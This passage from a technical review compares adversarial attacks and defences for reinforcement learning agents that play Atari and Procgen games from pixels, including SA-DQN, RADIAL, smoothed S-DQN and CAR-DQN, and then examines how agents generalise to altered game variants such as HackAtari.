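where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, measures how far the action probabilities can shift, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. As a guarantee, this is very weak. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards clipped to ±1, $C$ is 19,802, while no two discounted returns can differ by more than 200. For DQN, the distance is 0 if the top action survives and 1 if it doesn't, so one vulnerable state anywhere makes the bound useless. Its value lies in suggesting what to train for: the agent's choice should stay the same across $B(s)$.

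SA-DQN, their defended version of DQN, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-m\Big\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the top action for the true picture, and $m$ is a small margin. The inner part searches for the pixel change that brings a rival action's value closest to that of $a^*$, or furthest above it. Once $a^*$ leads by at least $m$ under the worst change, the penalty stops affecting training. Training can search for this change with PGD, which may miss the worst one, or use a *convex relaxation*, which calculates a limit that no allowed change can exceed. The relaxation worked better than PGD.

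Zhang and colleagues tested SA-DQN on four Atari games with pixel changes of up to 1/255 of the pixel range. Under ten-step PGD, the version trained with a convex relaxation scored 21.0 in Pong, 30.0 in Freeway, 1,232 in BankHeist and about 44,700 in RoadRunner, almost the same as without an attack. Ordinary DQN scored −21, 0 and 56 in the first three games under the same attack. Fifty steps of PGD did no more harm to SA-DQN than ten. The defence lowered the unattacked score in Freeway from 34 to 30.

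Another reported measure is the *action certification rate*, the share of frames on which calculated bounds prove that no change within ε can alter the agent's choice. SA-DQN's rate was 100 percent in Pong and Freeway, 98 percent in BankHeist and 47.5 percent in RoadRunner. The version trained with PGD had a rate of zero in all four games, even in Pong, where it scored a perfect 21 under attack. A low rate can therefore mean either that an agent is fragile or that the bounds are too loose to prove that it is robust.

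### RADIAL

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses bounds of this sort in training. Its method, RADIAL, first treats each pixel as an interval from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$ and passes the intervals through the network. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, for instance, it takes the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative one. At the last layer, each action's Q-value has a lower bound $\underline Q$ and an upper bound $\overline Q$ that hold for every permitted change to the picture.

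The calculation is fast, but its intervals may grow far wider than the true range. This is because it combines the worst values of all the inputs at each layer, even when no single picture could produce that combination.

If the lower bound of the agent's action $a$ is above the upper bound of every alternative $y$, no attack within the budget can change the choice. RADIAL penalises any overlap between them:

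$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_y Q_{\mathrm{diff}}(s,y)\cdot\max\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 Q_{\mathrm{diff}}(s,y)\big)\Big]$$

with $Q_{\mathrm{diff}}(s,y)=\max(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y))$. Suppose "up" has a value of 1.0 and a lower bound of 0.8, while "down" has a value of 0.6 and an upper bound of 0.9. The overlap is 0.1, the required margin adds 0.2, and multiplying by the difference of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.12. Now suppose "down" is worth 0.98 and has an upper bound of 1.18. The overlap is much larger, but the penalty is only about 0.008, because switching between two nearly equal actions hardly matters. SA-DQN uses the same margin for every pair of actions, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that it overestimated its action values in Freeway, which they attribute to that fixed margin.

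The total loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and this penalty. For the Atari agents, training starts from a fully trained standard agent and raises ε gradually from 0 to 1/255, because a full-strength penalty at the start could overwhelm what the agent has learned. The A3C version applies the same idea to action probabilities. For PPO, RADIAL uses the bounds inside the PPO objective, taking the lowest possible probability for actions that turned out well and the highest for those that turned out badly.

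#### The greedy worst-case reward

Oikarinen and colleagues objected that the action certification rate doesn't measure reward. An attacker who changes one early move may change the rest of the game. Ideally, a tester would try every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game.

Their substitute, the *greedy worst-case reward* (GWC), plays the game once. On each frame it

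1. calculates the bounds for every action,
2. keeps each action whose upper bound reaches the highest lower bound, since the attacker might be able to cause it, and
3. takes whichever of those the agent itself ranks lowest.

The return from this episode is the GWC. It can underestimate the true worst-case return, because loose bounds admit actions that no real attack could cause, or overestimate it, because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the lowest return. On the first 80 steps of Freeway, where an exhaustive search was feasible, GWC matched the search completely at three of the five budgets tested. At the other two, it was too high in 3 of 40 episodes.

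#### Results in Atari

These are average scores over 20 episodes in two of the four games. GWC uses a budget of 1/255.

| Game and agent | No attack | PGD 1/255 | PGD 3/255 | PGD 5/255 | GWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist: DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist: A3C | 1,109 | 1,102.5 | 534.5 | 115 | 0.5 |
| BankHeist: SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 1,196.5 |
| BankHeist: RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348 | 1,182.5 | 1,344.5 |
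| BankHeist: RADIAL-A3C | 1,036.5 | 975 | 949 | 712 | 851.5 |
| RoadRunner: DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner: A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 | 0 |
| RoadRunner: SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 |
| RoadRunner: RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 |
| RoadRunner: RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 | 31,885 |

In Pong, both RADIAL agents scored a perfect 21 at every attack budget, while SA-DQN fell to −19.75 at 5/255. In Freeway, RADIAL-DQN scored 33.2 without an attack and 29.1 at 5/255. RADIAL-DQN handles budgets up to five times the one it trained on better than SA-DQN does, and it loses very little score when there is no attack.

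### Two verdicts on an undefended A3C agent

In BankHeist, PGD attacks of size 1/255 reduce standard DQN's score by 98 percent and standard A3C's by less than 1 percent, although neither had any defensive training. This suggests that A3C is naturally robust to small attacks, but its greedy worst-case reward (GWC) of 0.5 suggests it is not.

Both numbers can be right, because PGD can overestimate the worst-case score and GWC can underestimate it. PGD tests one attack, which may have failed to find the harmful changes. GWC depends on the bounds, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that these tend to be loose for networks that didn't train with them. If the bounds are so wide that nearly every action seems possible on nearly every frame, GWC amounts to always choosing the action the agent rates lowest, and almost any agent would score zero that way. Together, the two tests place A3C's true worst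 case between about 0 and 1,102. A stronger attack or tighter bounds would narrow that range.

SA-DQN's results conflict in the same way in RoadRunner, where it scores 44,300 under PGD but has a GWC of zero. The RADIAL agents' results don't conflict, partly because their training tightened the bounds that GWC depends on. GWC is therefore a fair test of whether RADIAL training achieved its aim, but a poor way to compare RADIAL agents with agents trained differently.

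Oikarinen and colleagues offer two explanations for A3C's resistance to PGD. Their A3C network, unlike their DQN network, has max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch, so many small changes have no effect. They also point out that A3C samples its actions during training, which gives it more training in recovering from occasional bad moves, and untargeted attacks mostly cause moves of this kind.

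Max-pooling can't fully explain DQN's greater susceptibility, since Huang and colleagues found it even when every algorithm used the same network. The explanation from random training fits the results of both studies, but neither tested it directly, for example by training A3C with and without max-pooling. The DQN and A3C agents in the table differ in both encoder and algorithm, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

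### RADIAL-PPO in Procgen

Oikarinen and colleagues believed they were the first to test adversarial robustness in Procgen. They trained PPO and RADIAL-PPO with the IMPALA encoder for 25 million steps on 200 easy levels each of FruitBot, CoinRun and Jumper. They attacked the agents, which always took their most probable action, for 1,000 episodes on the training levels and another 1,000 on levels from the full range.

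| Game and agent | Training levels, no attack | Training levels, 5/255 | Unseen levels, no attack | Unseen levels, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot: PPO | 30.20 | 8.79 | 26.09 | 8.51 |
| FruitBot: RADIAL-PPO | 28.03 | 27.50 | 26.08 | 25.81 |
| CoinRun: PPO | 8.31 | 3.32 | 6.65 | 3.36 |
| CoinRun: RADIAL-PPO | 7.12 | 7.34 | 6.66 | 6.67 |
| Jumper: PPO | 8.69 | 3.42 | 4.22 | 3.15 |
| Jumper: RADIAL-PPO | 6.59 | 6.83 | 3.85 | 3.59 |

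Plain PPO again holds up better than plain DQN did in Atari. At a budget of 1/255, it keeps 76 to 85 percent of its score on the training levels. At 5/255, it loses most of its score in FruitBot and more than half in the other two games. The significance of a 3.4 in Jumper depends on the random floor, the score random play would earn there. RADIAL-PPO's score barely changes at any budget, and its resistance carries over to levels it has never seen.

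RADIAL-PPO has a smaller gap between training and unseen levels than PPO, but the scores don't show that the defence helps an agent generalise. In CoinRun, the gap shrinks from 1.66 to 0.46 because the training score fell, while the score on unseen levels stayed at about 6.7. In Jumper, RADIAL-PPO scores lower than PPO on both sets of levels when there is no attack, though its low score reliably holds up under attack.

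How the agents choose actions also changes the result. When they sampled their actions instead, PPO scored 7.99 on unseen CoinRun levels without an attack and RADIAL-PPO scored 7.14. The defence therefore lowered the score by about a tenth, though it had appeared not to lower it without sampling. Sampling also made the attack less effective. At 5/255, PPO scored 5.64 on those levels with sampling and 3.36 without it. In FruitBot, however, sampling lowered both agents' scores.

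### Stronger attacks and newer defences

Testing with PGD alone can make a defence look better than it is. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested the main DQN defences with PGD and with MinBest, an attack they trace to Huang and colleagues. Like PGD, MinBest is designed to make the agent's preferred action less likely. In Pong, at a budget of 5/255, RADIAL-DQN kept its perfect score of 21 under PGD but fell to 4.9 under MinBest. In RoadRunner, at the same budget, PGD did more damage than MinBest to every defended agent. An agent's recorded score should therefore be its lowest under several attacks.

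Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that tests of *smoothed* agents had missed a larger problem. A smoothed agent makes many copies of each picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes the action it chooses for the most copies. The noise tends to drown out an attacker's carefully arranged change. Earlier researchers added smoothing to agents that were already trained and had never learned to play from noisy pictures. When Sun and colleagues smoothed a RADIAL-DQN agent this way, its average score without an attack fell from 93 percent of ordinary DQN's score to 31 percent.

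Their own agent, S-DQN, puts a denoising network $D$ in front of a trained DQN and trains it to restore the clean picture and to keep the action values accurate. The agent then takes the action with the highest share of votes:

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\Pr_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\Big[a=\arg\max_{a'}Q\big(D(s+\delta),a'\big)\Big]$$

The vote shares also yield a guarantee. The winner $a_1$ can't lose to the runner-up $a_2$ if the total length of the attacker's change is below

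$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\tilde Q(s,a_1)\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(\tilde Q(s,a_2)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a vote of 90 to 10 percent, that length is 0.128. Changing every pixel of a single 84×84 picture by 1/255 makes a change of length 0.33, so even this lopsided vote would guarantee nothing against the smallest standard attack. S-DQN's practical results are much better than its guarantee.

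Ordinary PGD ignores the noise when calculating how to change the pixels. Sun and colleagues' version, S-PGD, accounts for it. At ε = 0.05, S-DQN scored 32.0 in Freeway under ordinary PGD and 6.6 under S-PGD. The corresponding scores in RoadRunner were 17,740 and 0. Earlier work tested smoothed DQN agents with ordinary PGD, so it probably overestimated their robustness.

S-DQN did best when Sun and colleagues built it on RADIAL, even under the stronger attack. The table shows average scores across Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, on a scale where ordinary DQN scores 1 without an attack. Sun and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents with S-PGD and the others with PGD.

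| Agent | No attack | ε = 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| S-DQN on ordinary DQN | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| S-DQN on RADIAL-DQN | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

An attack called PA-AD, which uses a second learning agent to plan the direction of the changes, lowered the last agent's score to 0.67 at ε = 0.05, while RADIAL-DQN scored 0.25 under the same attack. Smoothing requires more computation at run time because the agent needs many passes through the network to choose each action.

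Li and colleagues, who introduced CAR-DQN in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), dispute that robustness must lower the ordinary score. In the toy game that Zhang and colleagues used, an adversary can disguise a state as one that calls for a different move. A change of 1/255 to an Atari picture almost never does that, since the ball is still visibly in the same place and the best move stays the same. Li and colleagues prove that if no permitted disguise changes the best action, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy.

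On this account, DQN is fragile because its training keeps the *average* error in its action values small. The average can be tiny while the error is huge in a few odd corners that the agent never visits in normal play, and an attacker looks for exactly those corners. CAR-DQN instead reduces the largest error near each stored state:

$$\sum_i w_i\max_{\hat s_i\in B(s_i)}\Big|\,r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_i',a';\theta^-)-Q(\hat s_i,a_i;\theta)\,\Big|$$

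The weights $w_i$ give more influence to the examples with the largest errors. The proof is about a perfect policy, which training only approximates, so the method has to be judged by its scores. The next table gives the lower of each agent's two scores under PGD and MinBest in Li and colleagues' tests from February 2025. It includes WocaR-DQN, a 2022 method that trains on an estimate of the worst-case value.

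| Game and budget | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 1/255 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, 5/255 | −19.6 | 4.9 | 20.6 | 21.0 |
| Freeway, 1/255 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 33.2 |
| Freeway, 5/255 | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| BankHeist, 1/255 | 1,232 | 1,342 | 1,312 | 1,347 |
| BankHeist, 5/255 | 1,030 | 733 | 1,041 | 1,191 |
| RoadRunner, 1/255 | 44,960 | 45,990 | 45,636 | 47,526 |
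| RoadRunner, 5/255 | 3,074 | 23,248 | 6,538 | 15,592 |

At 1/255, the budget used in training, the better defences' scores no longer differ clearly in these four games. At 5/255, CAR-DQN leads in Pong and BankHeist, and RADIAL-DQN leads clearly in RoadRunner.

This comparison doesn't include S-DQN. On a scale like Sun and colleagues', CAR-DQN's PGD scores at 5/255 average roughly 0.73 across Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. S-DQN on RADIAL-DQN scores 0.93 at ε = 0.02, which is almost the same budget. The two teams used different attacks and procedures, so this is only weak evidence that the smoothed agent, S-DQN, is stronger.

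PPO has gained less from this work, at least on game images. Sun and colleagues tested S-PPO only on simulated robots, as did Li and colleagues with CAR-PPO. In those tasks the agent receives a short list of positions and speeds instead of an image. The main evidence that a PPO agent playing from pixels can be defended still comes from RADIAL's tests on three Procgen games.

### Four familiar games

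Since 2020, most of this research has reused Pong, Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers picked these games because they are easy for Q-learning agents. Oikarinen's group chose most of its own settings by performance in Pong, which is also one of the test games. SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and CAR-DQN were all built from the same standard DQN that Zhang and colleagues released for each game. This makes the comparison between defences fairer, but it doesn't show how well they would work on a different starting network.

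RADIAL's performance depends heavily on its margin, which is half the difference between two action values. With a margin of a quarter of the difference, its RoadRunner score without an attack fell from 44,495 to 20,385, and with three-quarters it fell to 4,870. One-half may not be the right choice for a new game.

Scores sometimes rise under attack, which Oikarinen and colleagues take as a sign that untargeted PGD is weak. An attack that only changes the agent's move may happen to improve its play. The argument is sound, but the rises they cite are weak evidence for it. RADIAL-PPO's gain in CoinRun, from 7.12 to 7.34, is about what chance would produce over 1,000 episodes, as are the gains in Jumper and Freeway. The Pong result under MinBest is much better evidence that PGD misses harmful perturbations.

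### Ordinary changes to the image

All of these defences assume that an attacker changes each pixel by a small amount. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tried changes that require no knowledge of the network: adjusting brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating, shifting or tilting the picture, and adding compression artefacts. Damage is measured as *impact*, the share of the agent's score above a fixed minimum that the change removes, so an impact of 1 means the score falls to that minimum.

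In BankHeist, an ordinary DQN-style agent's performance collapsed when the picture was rotated by 1.4 degrees (impact 0.997) or shifted by one pixel in each direction (0.985). A white-box attack had a similar impact (0.982). In JamesBond, a change in brightness and contrast had about twice the impact of the white-box attack (0.91 against 0.45), yet it altered the picture much less on a measure designed to match human perception.

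Korkmaz then applied the same changes to SA-DQN and RADIAL agents in BankHeist and Pong. Nearly all of them destroyed the defended agents too:

| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | BankHeist: SA-DQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
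| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Korkmaz also makes the stronger claim that defended agents are *less* robust to such changes than ordinary ones. The table doesn't show this. In BankHeist, blur ruins the other two agents but barely affects SA-DQN, and most of the remaining entries are too close to 1 to rank the agents. The claim rests on a separate experiment that varied the strength of each change. A mild increase in brightness made a defended agent's performance collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training makes an agent more robust to fine-grained changes but less robust to broad ones such as brightness.

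These findings are consistent with the results under PGD. Moving a white ball one pixel across a dark background changes the pixels at its edges by almost the full range from black to white, far more than the 5/255 that the defences covered. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and name contrast and brightness as future work. Li and colleagues cite Korkmaz's finding that state-of-the-art robust agents remain vulnerable, but their Atari tests use only small per-pixel changes.

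## Atari games with altered graphics or rules

Korkmaz's rotations and shifts distort only the game's picture. A tester can also change the game itself, for instance by adding traffic to Freeway or slowing the opponent in Pong. This is awkward because the ALE runs the machine code from the original cartridges and nobody has published the source code, so a researcher can't edit the line that sets a car's speed.

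Researchers can alter an Atari game's graphics or rules in several ways. The original console had switches for choosing between versions of a game, and the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) can operate them. A program can also repaint part of the screen before the agent sees it, or overwrite the game's working memory while the game is running.

### The console's own switches

Many Atari cartridges contained several versions of one game. A *mode* setting selects the version, and a separate *difficulty* setting often makes the game harder. Machado and colleagues added both settings to the ALE and called each combination a *flavour*. The ALE has 48 games with more than one flavour, and these games have 414 flavours in total.

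Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) published the first results for these flavours in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They value the modes because nobody designed them with a learning algorithm in mind, which is also why Machado and colleagues value the games. The console's limited hardware also kept the flavours of a game similar to each other.

They trained DQN with sticky actions for 50 million frames on the default flavour of Freeway, Hero, Breakout and Space Invaders. They then tested each agent for 100 episodes in other flavours of its game, without further training, and averaged the results over five runs. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch in each of those flavours. The table also includes agents trained on the default flavour with regularization, which is explained below.

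| Flavour | Main change | Trained on default | Trained on default with regularization | Trained on this flavour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 1 | More and faster vehicles, some of them buses | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, mode 1, difficulty 1 | The same, and a collision sends the player back to the start | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, mode 4 | Some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
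| Hero, mode 1 | Starts at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |
| Hero, mode 2 | Starts at a later level still | 34 | 30 | 326 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | Bricks stay invisible until the ball hits them | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1 | Shields move from side to side | 259 | 456 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1, difficulty 1 | The same, with a wider ship | 140 | 146 | 699 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 | Aliens stay invisible until hit | 179 | 290 | 518 |

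In the default flavours, DQN scored 31.4 in Freeway, 9,034 in Hero, 72.5 in Breakout and 699 in Space Invaders after the same amount of training. Most of that skill did not carry over to the other flavours. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road and scores a point for each crossing, so moving up and avoiding the cars works in every flavour. The agent evidently learned something narrower, because its score halved when some cars changed speed.

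Agents trained from scratch in a new flavour help to show whether a low score there is due only to the flavour being hard. In Space Invaders with moving shields, DQN agents trained from scratch scored 754, slightly more than DQN's 699 in the default game, so this flavour is no harder for DQN to learn. The agent trained in the default game scored only 259 with moving shields. The comparison is less clear for Freeway's mode 1, because DQN usually failed to learn it from scratch too.

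Farebrother and colleagues also report the best score from repeating a single action throughout the game. In Freeway's mode 1, always moving up scores 5.0, far more than the trained agent's 0.2. In Hero's mode 1, the best repeated action scores 76, about the same as the agent's 82.

The agent trained on the default game transferred best to Breakout with invisible bricks, where it scored about two-thirds as much as agents trained on that version. This is plausible because a player mainly needs to keep the paddle under the ball, which stays visible.

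Farebrother and colleagues also tested the agents every 500,000 frames during training. In both mode 1 flavours of Freeway, scores rose at first and then fell as training continued on the default game. This pattern is typical of *overfitting*, in which a network keeps adapting to its training examples and gets worse on others. The pattern was not clear in the other games.

### What regularization added

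Farebrother and colleagues combined two forms of regularization, a common remedy for overfitting. *Dropout* randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step so that the network can't rely on just a few of them. They used a rate of 5 percent in the convolutional layers and 10 percent in the first dense layer. *ℓ2 regularization* adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the size of the weights.

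The regularized agents did better in all three new Freeway flavours, and in mode 1 they also beat the agents trained there from scratch. But their scores of 5.8 and 4.4 in the two mode 1 flavours are close to the 5.0 and 4.2 earned by repeating a single action, so regularization may have done little more than preserve the agents' tendency to move up. Farebrother and colleagues also tuned the strength of both methods on Freeway, so the gains in that game are probably overstated. Results in the other games were mixed. The score in Space Invaders with moving shields rose from 259 to 456, though with a large spread between runs, while the score in Breakout fell.

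Regularization helped more when the agents could keep learning. Farebrother and colleagues trained agents on a new flavour for 50 million frames, starting from the weights learned in the default game. In Freeway's mode 1, agents that started from regularized weights scored 25.4, compared with 22.5 for those that started from ordinary weights. In Hero's mode 1, they scored 4,105 with regularized weights and 497 with ordinary ones.

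Those agents had trained for 100 million frames in total, so the fairest comparison is with an agent trained only on the new flavour for all 100 million. Such an agent scored only 7.5 in Freeway's mode 1, but in Hero's mode 1 it scored 5,027, more than the agent that started from regularized weights. Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the Freeway score was low because points are so rare in mode 1 that an agent with random weights hardly ever scores, while one that already tends to go up scores sooner.

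### Driving videos behind the game

Modes change several things at once, and some make the game harder. Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the rules and changed only the background. Their program replaces every pure black pixel in an Atari frame with the pixel at the same position in a video of cars driving. It uses successive video frames, so the background moves as it would in a real scene.

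One study trained PPO, DQN, A2C and ACKTR on 16 games, mostly ones with black backgrounds. A2C is a simpler relative of PPO, and ACKTR limits the size of each policy update in a different way from PPO. With video playing in the background, agents failed completely in some games but scored only slightly lower in others.

The video makes the picture unpredictable as well as more complex. To separate the two effects, Zhang, Wu and Pineau also tried a background of random noise that changed on every frame. In the four games they compared most closely, agents did best on plain black, worse on noise and worst on video. In Amidar, PPO and ACKTR played almost as well with noise as with black, but their scores fell sharply with video. In Beam Rider, none of the algorithms learned a good policy with either noise or video.

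Zhang, Wu and Pineau's agents trained with the videos from the start, whereas Farebrother's DQN agents were tested on new flavours without training on them first. The video experiment therefore measures whether an algorithm can learn to ignore a busy background. It gives little evidence of how an agent trained on a black background would react to a busy one. It also doesn't test agents on new backgrounds, because the training and test videos came from the same set of 840.

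Some of the drop in performance may come from lost information. The agents saw 84×84 greyscale pictures, in which a small bright ball can be hard to tell from a bright patch of road. The program also replaces any black pixels that belong to the game's own objects.

Zhang, Wu and Pineau suggest that agents whose performance dropped only slightly may be playing open-loop, without using the picture. They had seen this in simulated robot tasks, where PPO and A2C learned equally good policies when the whole picture was random noise. In Atari they replaced only the background, so the small drops could also mean that the agents had learned to pick out the game's objects.

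### Overwriting the memory

An Atari game stores the values that change during play, such as the position of the ball or the colour of a car, in a small working memory. Researchers can work out what each memory cell holds by watching how it changes. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) uses this information to alter games while they run. Its first release had 50 variations of 16 games.

In Freeway, for example, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to zero turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and setting them all to the same number makes the cars travel side by side at the same speed.

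HackAtari can make a change once, at the start of an episode, or repeat it at every step. Removing an enemy usually requires repeating the change at every step, because the game's program would otherwise bring the enemy back. HackAtari can also replace the reward, for instance to reward an agent in Seaquest for rescuing divers.

HackAtari edits the game's working memory, so it can't change the fixed program and data on the cartridge. In Kangaroo, for example, it can remove the monkeys but can't move the ladders the player climbs to rescue a joey.

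### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong shows why a researcher might want to change one part of a game. The computer controls the left paddle and the agent controls the right. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, even while the ball is moving away from it.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle is high when the ball is high, so an agent can learn where the ball is without looking at it. The paddle is also much larger than the ball, which is tiny in an 84×84 image. A policy that moves to the opponent's height can return many balls, and in ordinary training it earns almost the same reward as one that tracks the ball.

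Delfosse and other researchers had already found signs of this shortcut in agents trained on Pong. When they hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents could no longer catch the ball. *Importance maps*, which mark the parts of a picture that influence a network's choice, had not revealed the problem because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly.

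The LazyEnemy variation in HackAtari stops the opponent from following the ball while the ball is heading for the agent. At each step, the program compares the ball's current and previous positions to determine its direction. If the ball is heading for the agent, the program resets the opponent's paddle to the height at which it last hit the ball. The opponent can move again once the agent returns the ball.

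Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle twice, in cells 21 and 50. Changing cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites the new value at the next step without using it, so LazyEnemy has to write to cell 21.

Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 80 and the ball reaches the agent's side at height 140. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle would also be near 140 by then. In LazyEnemy the paddle is still at 80, so an agent that copies its height will miss. An agent that watches the ball should do at least as well as before, because the ball moves the same way and the opponent now starts moving late for every return.

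PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 there and −12.6 in LazyEnemy. Matches go to 21 points, so the agents still won about eight points per match in LazyEnemy, compared with about one for random play, which scored −20.1. The trained agents therefore depended heavily on the opponent's behaviour but retained some useful skill. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy scored 18.1, so the same algorithm can learn to play well without that cue.

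### The first comparison with people

In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues tested eight other variations in the same way. They trained PPO agents for 10 million frames, which is short for Atari, and averaged the results over three runs. People practised on the original games and then played both versions. Each human average comes from at least three players.

| Game and change | PPO: original | PPO: changed | PPO trained on changed game | People: original | People: changed | Random: changed |
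|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Freeway: cars at equal speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 0 |
| Freeway: cars in one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Frostbite: ice stays still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 | 59 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 | 0 |
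| Ms. Pac-Man: another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 | 135 |
| Pong: LazyEnemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 | 109 |

PPO's score fell in all nine variations, while the human average rose in every one except one-armed Boxing. The agents' losses are mostly large, but the human gains are harder to interpret. In Pong, people gained 1.5 points, far less than the spread between players. In Freeway, they gained 7.6 points when all the cars had the same colour, which shouldn't make the road easier to cross. Extra practice or differences between a few players could explain that rise and have inflated the other gains too.

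The zero scores in the Kangaroo and Donkey Kong variations also need careful interpretation, because PPO scored zero even when it trained on them. In the original Kangaroo, an agent can earn points by punching monkeys. Without enemies, it has to climb to the joey and may never get far enough to receive a reward if it explores at random. Removing the enemies makes the game less dangerous but also removes the points PPO was learning from. People find this version easier because they already know where to go.

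### HackAtari with longer training and more players

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) addressed some of these weaknesses. By then HackAtari had more than 200 variations. The agents trained with sticky actions for 200 million frames, twenty times as many as in 2024, and each played 30 episodes per game. Delfosse and Blüml list the paper as a preprint presented at two workshops in 2025.

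The paper tested four DQN-style agents: DQN, C51, M-DQN and i-DQN. C51 predicts a distribution of returns for each action, M-DQN adds a bonus to the reward for actions that the current policy already favours, and i-DQN learns several successive updates of the action values at once. The other pixel-based agents were PPO and IMPALA, where IMPALA refers to both the training algorithm and the encoder of that name. The paper also tested object-centric agents, which receive a processed image that singles out the game's objects.

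The main text gives the number of variations tested as 30, but the appendix lists 32. The list is more reliable because it names each variation. The paper also gives inconsistent participant counts for its human study, which covered 15 games. It reports that 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions, but elsewhere it gives the number of participants as 134. The figure of 128 fits the paper's account of the exclusions.

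The larger tests confirmed the pattern from 2024. Agents performed much worse on variations meant to be easier, while people did better on 13 of the 15 variations in the human study. Delfosse and Blüml give the example of Freeway, where agents failed to cross a road of stationary cars.

The paper measures losses in points of *expert-normalised score*, which are easy to mistake for percentages. Such a scale usually puts random play at 0 and a reference expert at 100, and a strong agent can score well above 100. An agent that falls from 300 to 200 loses 100 points, or a third of its score, while one that falls from 120 to 40 loses only 80 points but two-thirds of its score. Readers therefore need each agent's original score to compare the losses.

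### Does failing an easier game reveal a shortcut?

Delfosse and colleagues take these losses as evidence that the agents learned shortcuts. They argue that someone who understands that the aim of Freeway is to cross without being hit should have no trouble when the cars stop, so an agent that fails must have learned some other rule that happened to work in the original game.

In earlier robustness tests, the altered game was often harder, so an agent's lower score might only have reflected the difficulty. In the 2025 study, most people did better on all but two of the variations. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain agents' lower scores on the variations where people improved, but it could still explain them on the other two.

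The comparison shows that people adapt better than agents, but much of their advantage may come from knowledge they had before they played the game. A person already knows that stationary cars are safe to walk past. The agent started with random weights and has seen only Freeway, where the cars always move.

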